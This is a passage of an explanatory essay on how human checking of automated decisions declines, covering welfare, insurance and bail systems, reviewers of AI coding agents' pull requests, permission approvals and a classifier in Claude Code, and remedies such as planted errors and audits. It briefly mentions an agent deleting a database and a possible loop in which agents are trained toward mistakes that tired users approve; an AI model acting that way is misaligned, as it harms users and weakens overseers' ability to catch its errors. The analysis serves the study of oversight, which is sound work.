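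VioGén's workload grew from about 69,000 active cases in January 2022 to more than 100,000 by November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). About 85% of the women in those cases were labelled as facing little risk of further harm. Spain overhauled the system in January 2025, and the article says that police receive training in overruling its recommendations. Training should help officers who doubt a score but don't know whether they may change it, though it does little for those who have no time to think about the case. Outsiders can't tell which problem is more common because the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and had refused an outside audit, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

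### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

Cigna, an American health insurer, covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Its software PxDx picks out claims to refuse, and a company doctor has to sign each refusal. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained company documents showing that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

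Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, it would take 20,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 60 doctors full-time for the two months. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and the software let doctors sign without opening one, even though the procedure and many states' insurance laws provided for a doctor's review. The published figure counts the denials that doctors signed, so it can't be used to calculate an override rate, but the checking rate for these claims must have been close to zero. There is no sign that it had ever been higher.

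Cigna replied that it had built the system to speed up the approval of claims for certain routine procedures. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna also said the technology checks the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and gets doctors paid faster. This may well be true of many claims, but it applies more to those Cigna paid quickly than to the 300,000 it refused. If a refusal depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor who spends four minutes on the file may add nothing. That is a reason to leave the doctor out altogether, but it doesn't justify recording a medical review that took a second.

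Doctors at the company also had time targets for the cases they did read. ProPublica's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients* (2024), republished by the campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" for each type of case. Doctors had four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request to approve expensive treatment in advance, and four and a half for a decision about discharge from hospital. Dr Debby Day, who had worked there, said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. She was in dispute with the company, so her account gives only one side, but the evidence for the listed times doesn't depend on it.

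In 2023 two members of Cigna plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California. They allege that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The complaint uses the same average of 1.2 seconds, but an allegation does not independently confirm the number.

Some lawmakers have tried to rule out this kind of signature. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* explains that a medical director must now individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation. The requirement for individual review excludes signing 50 denials at once.

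The rest of the rule is harder to enforce. It should raise the checking rate, but a director who opens each file for ten seconds could claim to have complied, and the detection rate would barely rise. An insurer might also argue that a refusal over mismatched codes is not a decision about medical necessity. Knight, whose article comes from a vendor with an interest in the subject, writes that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation the reviewer saw.

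### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania kept the scores that its staff saw, and a fault in the software later made those records very informative. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to "screen in", or send to a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later have to leave home or become the subject of another call. If the score for leaving home was 18 or more, the screen displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker could leave such a call uninvestigated only with a supervisor's approval.

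For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero for facts about a family, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high, though most were close to the correct value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did in 11,802 referrals.

| Calls | Share that workers screened in |
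|---|---|
| All calls with the mandatory label on screen | 66% |
| Calls with that label only because of the fault or other wrong inputs | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all other calls | about 30% |

Workers departed from the mandatory label in about a third of cases, even though this required approval, and did so more often when the label was wrong. They were also about twice as likely to screen in a call with a middling score if the correct score was higher. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of these underestimated calls, compared with 15% of the others in the same band. The social workers may have read the same records, so their decisions are not fully independent evidence, but they do suggest that the extra investigations were worthwhile.

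The fault accidentally seeded errors, giving the researchers scores that were wrong by the software's own rules. Most research on risk scores has no such errors to study, because a score is a forecast, and if a child with a score of 19 comes to no harm, that doesn't show the score was wrong.

Workers could respond to the errors because they had the call and the county's records on everyone involved, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If a family has been the subject of three earlier calls but the faulty query returns none, the score will be too low, but a worker who opens the family's history will see all three. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) also says in its summary of the research that workers had access to the correct welfare history where the software had miscalculated it. By contrast, the clinician who reviewed Derek Burt's ambulance call had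 only incomplete notes.

It is less certain that workers noticed the faults in the scores. A worker who based her decision on the call and the records, and gave the score only moderate weight, would have produced much the same pattern without suspecting a fault. The correct score summarizes those records, so her decisions would agree with it more than with the faulty one. Whether she spotted the error or never depended on the score makes no difference to the children, but it would matter a great deal if a county showed workers the score without the records to save time.

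The score did influence the workers' decisions. Among calls that would have correctly received a mandatory label, workers screened in 58% before August 2016 and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted this over time and describe the increase as sharp and persistent. Their data end in December 2017, after 17 months, and cover the staff as a whole, so they can't rule out a slower change or changes in individual workers that cancelled each other out.

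### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and on what terms. Judges received the assessment but still made the decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than one million criminal cases. She found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits.

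The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger rise among those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the website.

Over several years, Kentucky's judges did what the automated risk assessment indicated in a shrinking share of cases. This is easy to mistake for a decline in checking, but judges who grew complacent would have followed the assessment more and overridden it less.

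Suppose a judge deals with 100 low-risk defendants a year. She reads every file, and releases 80 defendants without bail in 2012 and 70 in 2016. Her adherence to the tool falls from 80% to 70%, but her checking rate stays at 100%. A colleague who releases all 100 without reading any files has perfect adherence and a checking rate of zero. Judges in Kentucky made these decisions without a mandatory assessment before 2011. They may have kept forming their own view and started giving it more weight again, or they may have stopped reading the assessments, much as doctors stop reading alerts. Under either explanation, the judges still made the decisions themselves and the tool influenced them less.

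Falling adherence is not necessarily an improvement or a loss. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime had increased along with releases, which gave judges some reason to follow the tool less. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in which judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges can make errors that the tool would not have made. Turnover among judges may also explain part of the decline in adherence.

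*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which examines judges' resistance to another risk tool, criticises many studies for assuming, "with no empirical basis", that officials rely on predictions uncritically. The evidence from Kentucky supports that criticism for judges. The assumption looks much more reasonable in a Polish job centre, and the difference needs explaining.

### What it costs to disagree

Much of the difference may come from how much time or trouble each official faced for accepting a label and for changing it. Polish counsellors risked trouble only when they changed a profile. Limongi described the same imbalance in hospital systems that require staff to justify every disagreement.

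The comparison can be written as a rule. Let *q* be how likely the official thinks it is, after looking at the case, that the label is wrong. Let *L* be the loss she feels if a wrong label stands, *k* the cost of making a change, *B* the blame she expects if she changes a label that was right, and *A* whatever it costs her to accept. Changing the label is worth it to her when

*q·L* + *A* > *k* + (1 − *q*)·*B*

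which rearranges to

*q* > (*k* + *B* − *A*) / (*L* + *B*)

With *L* = 100, *k* = 10, no blame for a mistaken change and no burden from accepting a label, she changes any label that she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If she expects blame of 100 for a mistaken change, she waits until she is 55% sure the label is wrong. She will then seldom change a label even after reading a file carefully, so she has less reason to read the next one. An organisation that punishes mistaken overrides can therefore reduce both the detection rate and the checking rate without anyone deciding to check less. If the same blame applies but accepting the label carries a burden of 60, the threshold falls to 25%.

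| System | Departures from the label | Cost of departing | Cost of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Just under 1% | Scarce time, possible trouble with a supervisor | Almost nothing |
| VioGén | About 5% in 2014, all upward | More protection for the police to provide | Nothing at the time |
| Cigna | No published rate | Minutes with the file | About a second |
| Allegheny County | About 34% of mandatory labels | A supervisor's approval | One of a limited number of investigations |
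| Kentucky | Increased after the first months | Little, as the judge has the final say | Possible public blame if a released defendant offends |

The entries for Spain and Kentucky are partly inference. In Spain, VioGén's designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so an officer who raises a level is asking for patrols that may not exist. If the officer keeps the computed level and the woman is attacked, the officer can point to that level. Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for the decision.

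In Allegheny County, needing a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label did not stop workers from doing it. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it had no capacity for more. Accepting a doubtful label therefore used up an investigation that another child might need, which gave workers a reason to challenge it. The supervisor's approval also meant that they would not bear the blame alone.

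De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland that offers some evidence against this explanation. People had made mistakes in working out the recommended sentences, and judges tended to go along with mistakes that made sentences for violent offences too short but discounted those that made sentences too long. If judges mainly feared blame for being lenient, they should have been quick to catch the recommendations that were too short. The officials in the five systems also differed in more than their incentives. Judges and hotline workers had plenty of their own information about each case and a recognised role in weighing it, while a doctor signing a batch at Cigna had not opened the files.

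Allegheny's data would allow a fairly clean test. Calls scoring 17 and 18 for the chance that a child will leave home carry almost the same risk, and workers have the same kinds of records for both, but only calls scoring 18 get the mandatory label, which workers need approval to refuse. If workers screened in many more calls at 18 than at 17, the difference would mostly reflect the label and the extra effort of refusing it.

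## Human review of AI coding agents

When an AI coding agent proposes a change to a program, the site that hosts the code usually records who reviewed the change, what they decided and when. These records let researchers follow the same reviewers from their first AI-written change to their latest, which few of the studies of hospitals, ambulance services or welfare offices could do. Code review differs from triage, though, because reviewers aren't sorting cases by urgency.

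### From request to merged code

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes the process for GitHub Copilot. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, assigns the agent a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent writes the code and opens a pull request. With OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, a developer starts the agent directly. A reviewer then approves the change, requests corrections, or comments without giving a verdict. If the agent revises its code, the reviewer may look again, so one pull request can have several reviews.

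Many pull requests from AI coding agents get no human review. Much of the research on this uses AIDev, a dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), its main subset holds 33,596 agent pull requests from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and only 24.2% received a formal review. Some of the others were probably reviewed informally. About two-thirds of the subset came from Codex, which opens pull requests under the account of the developer who launched it, and that developer may have read the code first.

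### Four hundred reviewers over time

The preprint *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. It split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and also grouped the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time.

| Measure | Periods compared | Earlier | Later |
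|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and last tenths | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | First and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | First and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait from pull request to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is "reflexive habituation", in which busy reviewers get used to approving and look less closely. The rise in approvals is too consistent to be chance. But only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The median reviewer had 17 reviews, or about eight in each half, so one extra approval in a half would raise that reviewer's rate for the half by 12 percentage points. The data therefore support a change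 in the average but are weak evidence about any one reviewer.

The data also cover a short period. In the part of AIDev that *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analyses, Copilot's pull requests span 11 weeks from 19 May 2025, while Devin's span 32 weeks. Copilot had by far the most repeat reviewers, and their approval rate rose by 9.1 points. For Devin, the rate rose by 3.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 8.3). Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who were in their first weeks with a new product and may still have been learning what it could do.

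The sample probably leaves out reviewers who lost patience with the agents, because someone who gave up after six poor changes would not have reached the required ten reviews. The 400 reviewers who did were only 16% of those in the dataset, and they will tend to include people whose opinion of the agents was improving.

### Fewer rounds can look like more approvals

The approval rate in this study is the share of reviews that were approvals, not the share of pull requests that reviewers accepted. If a reviewer comments on a pull request twice and then approves it, the approval rate is one in three. If the agent later needs only one round of comments, the rate rises to one in two, even though the reviewer accepted every pull request in both periods. If each pull request ended in exactly one approval, the rise from 30.1% to 36.8% would mean that the average number of reviews per pull request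 fell from 3.3 to 2.7.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

If reviewers had become much more lenient, we would also expect them to merge a larger share of agents' pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no significant difference in the odds of merging between any two consecutive quarters in which agents were in use. Multiplying its estimates together gives odds about 11% higher in the last quarter than in the first. That study used different data, so it doesn't refute the preprint, but a large drop in standards should have been easier to see.

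### Why better code would also reduce comments

Yu and colleagues give particular weight to the 22% fall in comments. They reason that reviewers whose growing trust in the agents was justified would approve more changes but inspect them just as carefully. But reviewers comment mostly when they find something wrong, so the number of comments, like the override rate, falls both when there are fewer errors and when reviewers notice fewer of them.

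The fall in comments may be a by-product of the rise in approvals rather than separate evidence. Suppose approving reviews never contain line comments and all other reviews average 1.40 throughout. In the first tenth, 72.1% of reviews did not approve, which gives 1.01 comments per review. In the last tenth, 57.6% did not approve, which gives 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. The increase in approvals alone could therefore account for nearly all of the fall. Real approvals probably carry a few comments, which would make this effect somewhat smaller. The same mechanism helps explain why the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, a correlation that the preprint presents as support for habituation.

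Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were only slightly shorter, at about 17 words each compared with 18. This is weak evidence that the reviewers were not rushing.

### What the preprint's other comparisons rule out

Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But we would also expect this if the agents got better and the human programmers didn't. If teams gave agents more of the easy jobs, people would have been left with harder ones, which could also lower the approval rate for human-written changes.

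Going by the start dates in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, nearly all agent pull requests in January came from Devin, and the other agents arrived between late February and May. The monthly trend therefore partly compares Devin with the other agents.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that approval rose with experience. They checked that pull requests had not become smaller, and found similar rises across three agents among people who reviewed work from more than one. These checks make it less likely that a single software update explains the result. They don't rule out another explanation, which Yu and colleagues don't consider, that reviewers learn to use the agents better. A maintainer who assigns work to Copilot learns which jobs it handles well and how precisely to describe them. The code that maintainer reviews could then improve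 over time, even if the model never changed.

The longer wait is also ambiguous. It runs from the opening of a pull request to its review, and the reviewer may spend most of that time asleep or on other work. A growing backlog would lengthen the wait, but a reviewer who gets to a change after 13 hours may spend 20 minutes reading it or only 20 seconds.

The preprint acknowledges that it did not directly measure code quality over time, and that approving more of the agents' work would be rational if the agents had improved. Habituation remains possible, but the data are no stronger evidence for it than for better code.

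### How to tell the two explanations apart

An independent panel could review a random sample of early and late pull requests, in mixed order and without dates. If the panel accepted more of the late ones by about the same margin as the original reviewers, the code had improved. If it accepted both groups at about the same rate, the original reviewers had lowered their standards.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did something similar, but to score AI coding agents. Four maintainers judged 296 AI-generated pull requests and 47 human-written ones that projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the merged human code, and METR used that figure as the baseline for the agents. If experienced maintainers would reject about a third of the code that colleagues had already accepted, a panel would need a large sample to detect a change of a few points.

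Faults found after merging would provide another test, since they should become rarer if the agents improved and more common if the reviewers became careless. Projects already record bug fixes and reverts, although linking each one to the change that introduced the fault takes work. A team could also plant the same kinds of fault in early and late pull requests and measure directly whether its reviewers caught fewer of the later ones.

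### More changes get a review than before

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report a trend they describe as the opposite of the preprint's. They traced 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests merged in these projects had received no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written changes.

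The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Agarwal and colleagues measured something close to the checking rate, while the preprint is about how well people check when they do review. Suppose reviewers looked at half of the merged changes in 2025 and recognised 80% of the faults in them, so they caught 40% of all faults. If they now look at 88% but recognise only 60%, they catch 53%, and the project would be safer even though each review would be worse. The study periods also barely overlap, since AIDev's main subset ends in July 2025.

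The early gap in review was partly selective. Projects that merged agents' work unread did so for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers were deciding which changes needed review. This is a simple form of triage and may be a sensible use of time. However, these figures describe projects, not individuals. Cautious projects may have adopted agents later than careless ones, which would raise the overall rate of review without anyone changing their habits.

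In an average project, the only human in the discussion was the person behind the pull request for 40.1% of agent changes, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. In one sense, a developer who checks an agent's code is reviewing someone else's work. But if the developer asked the agent for the wrong thing, a colleague would be more likely to notice. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' changes get less independent review than human-written ones if this developer counts as the author, and more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

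### Checking that stops without anyone noticing

Review records can't show what reviewers were thinking. *Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. They said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after it kept doing well, which can be reasonable when errors are rare. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third checked more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

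The researchers then watched 36 people, aged 19 to 35, complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. One silent fault was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

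Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%), although they did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases (92%). A log of their activity would have recorded a check in each of those 65 cases. In five cases, they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

People who fixed a silent fault also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This is another reason to be cautious about using the number of comments to measure attention.

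The experiment gives limited evidence that a visible failure makes people check harder. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Renewed attention may therefore fade after a single success. However, the second group had only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. Across the whole experiment, participants caught about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure as after one.

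Participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, so checking did not decline over the session. Between rounds they saw their first-round results, a clearer warning than programmers usually get at work. One participant said the results made him suspect "a trap in the questions".

### From approving each step to watching

Users can also supervise an agent while it works. Before August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission by default before running a command or modifying a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Users could turn on automatic approval and could interrupt the agent at any time.

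Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each action, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

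This is plausible, because a user who interrupts must have been watching at that moment. But the number of interruptions is a poor measure of errors caught. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

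A rate per turn can also mislead if turns get longer, because the same behaviour can look like more supervision when counted per turn and less when counted per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one message from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. If new users resemble those novices and experienced users resemble those experts, interruptions fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even as they rise from 5% to 9% of turns. The comparison is rough because that study rated people's knowledge of the task at hand, not their time with the product.

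The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. They signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, so they averaged about five sessions a day. Some may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To show that people change, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session, as Yu and colleagues did with reviewers.

I think Anthropic is probably right that many experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, but that doesn't mean they supervise it as well as before. Watching works when a mistake is easy to undo. If the agent deletes a database, interrupting it ten seconds later doesn't help, but a user who read the permission request could have refused it. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* watched YouTube while his agent worked, so he was neither approving its actions nor monitoring them.

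### Dangerous commands among routine requests

People who use coding agents also review a queue of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

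Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence in this section that people check less as requests accumulate, because a planted command is dangerous whether or not the agent's other work has improved. Checking was weak even early in a session, when testers approved about five in six of these commands.

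The announcement doesn't say whether the researchers chose the position of the command at random. If they didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and might have been more careful with their employer's code. The decline happened within one session, so a night's sleep might reverse it.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automatic classifier that approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers had refused six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point. The announcement does not include the number of safe commands the classifier blocked in the same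 test, which is also needed for a fair comparison.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they haven't simply stopped reading what it shows them. They judge a plan by what they want, which they know better than anyone, and many rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a caught error. Users have much less to contribute when they are asked to approve a single command in the middle of a task.

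Many users had already removed the check for some or all commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Commands approved this way produce no request, so the 97% doesn't include them. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic turned the classifier on by default for new sessions on several of its plans. From then on, the people who still approve each step will increasingly be those who chose to, so their approval rate won't be comparable with the earlier one.

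## Ways of keeping reviewers checking

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by letting software make most approval decisions. A hospital or welfare office often can't do this, because the reviewer has information that the software lacks or because the law requires a person to decide. It has to keep people checking, and how to do that depends on why the checking declined. A reviewer who trusts the software too much needs a different remedy from one who is exhausted or one whose managers have moved her to other work.

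In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list more than 20 remedies, many from earlier research on automation. They argue that supervising AI agents weakens the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train agents partly on users' approvals, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may produce agents whose mistakes are easier to approve.

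Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from people who were using AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and not reviewing anything. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be difficult, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it. They didn't test any of the remedies, so the evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

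### Planted threats in passengers' bags

One proposed remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers a break, another task or retraining when they miss one. Many airports already test their X-ray screeners with planted threats, a technique called threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

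Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. A screener who doesn't react within a set time gets a message about the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

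Planting threats also makes them less rare, which should help because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In a simulated surveillance task described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed how 728 screeners at one European airport responded to 1.2 million planted threats over four years. They compared these responses with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted threats therefore help to identify who is better at finding real ones,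 but they overstate how well screeners do, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items.

The average score on planted threats rose over the four years. The airport had no comparison group working without planted threats, so the rise can't be attributed to the testing. Buser and colleagues suggest that screeners may have improved through experience or training, the airport may have selected better screeners, or screeners may have become familiar with the pictures. A typical screener met about 345 planted threats every six months, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, so would have seen any one picture only about once in three years. Screeners therefore seem more likely to have learned what planted objects generally look like than to have memorised individual pictures.

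Staff have a reason to learn this, because many airports retrain screeners with low scores. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much the flaws helped screeners. They had 83 screeners search the same images and found that threats were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. They estimate that without those images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The distortion is small, but the estimate doesn't cover the more serious risk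 that screeners start looking for image flaws instead of threats.

### Planted errors in a triage queue

A triage service would have far fewer planted errors than an airport, which limits what it could learn about individual reviewers. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of luck. In the first six months of the airport data, the figures in Buser and colleagues fit a simple formula for a score based on *n* planted threats:

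reliability ≈ *n* / (*n* + 40)

If reviewers differ as much as screeners do, each would need to be tested on about 93 planted errors for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. With ten planted errors, the reliability would be 0.2, so four-fifths of the variation between reviewers' scores would be luck. A manager who used those scores to retrain the lowest scorers would mostly be picking people who had been unlucky.

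The same ten errors per reviewer are much more useful for judging the whole office. If ten reviewers each get ten errors and together catch 80 of the 100, the office's true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. A later fall to 50% would be obvious, even if the override rate had barely changed.

The airport system reveals each planted threat as soon as the screener responds or runs out of time. Triage software could correct a planted level as soon as a nurse accepted it, before the patient's place in the queue changed, but the correction would interrupt the nurse while she was treating a patient. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat.

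Realistic planted errors are also expensive to write. A form that mentions crushing chest pain but carries a routine label is easy to write, but reviewers who catch it might still miss a changing patch of skin in somebody who has had cancer before. Specialists have to spend time writing harder cases, and the service needs a steady supply of new ones to replace the old.

### Deciding before seeing the label

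Another remedy is to hide the automated label until the reviewer has chosen her own. This addresses automation bias, because a label she hasn't seen can't influence her first judgement.

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others used a "cognitive forcing" design, which encourages people to think first. They had to make an initial choice unaided, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

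| How participants got advice | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked it when the advice was wrong | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 42% | 49% | – |
| Shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse on questions where the advice was wrong than people who had no advice. The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

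Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, which suggests that forcing made people worse on the questions where the advice was right. The averages imply that people subject to forcing picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. With those effects, it would cause more errors than it prevented wherever the software was wrong less than about 21% of the time. In an office where 2% of 1,000 labels are wrong, it would prevent about four errors and cause about 49.

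That calculation is probably too pessimistic for triage, because these participants were right only 42% of the time without help. A triage nurse has better judgement and should lose less by relying on it. A missed emergency also matters more than an unnecessary upgrade. But the calculation shows why a remedy that looks good when the software fails often may be a poor choice when failures are rare.

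Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their trust in the advice and their reported desire to use the system weren't significantly lower. Those who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which they prefer. The study took participants about 15 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

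In a later experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, *Who Goes First?*, 2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the tool less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

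How much time this method adds depends on the job. A triage nurse has already met the patient and could enter a level in seconds. Someone who reviews referral letters would have to read every letter, so the software would save no reading time. Using the method on a random sample of cases would limit the added time. Reviewers in a hurry could also enter the same middle level each time and then accept whatever label appears, but an unusual run of identical first answers would be easy to spot.

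Explaining the software's reasons would be quicker for reviewers, but Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias. In the research they reviewed, people were less complacent when they put more effort into verification.

### Independent audit with feedback

In an independent audit, a specialist rescores a random sample of cases without seeing the label or the reviewer's decision. The reviewers then find out what they missed, including errors in cases where they agreed with the software.

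The sample has to be large enough to contain some errors. Let *p* here be the share of the audited labels that are wrong. The chance that *n* random cases include no wrong label is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the auditor recognises only 80% of errors, 0.8*p* replaces *p*.

| Labels that are wrong | Cases needed, perfect auditor | Cases needed, auditor who catches 80% |
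|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

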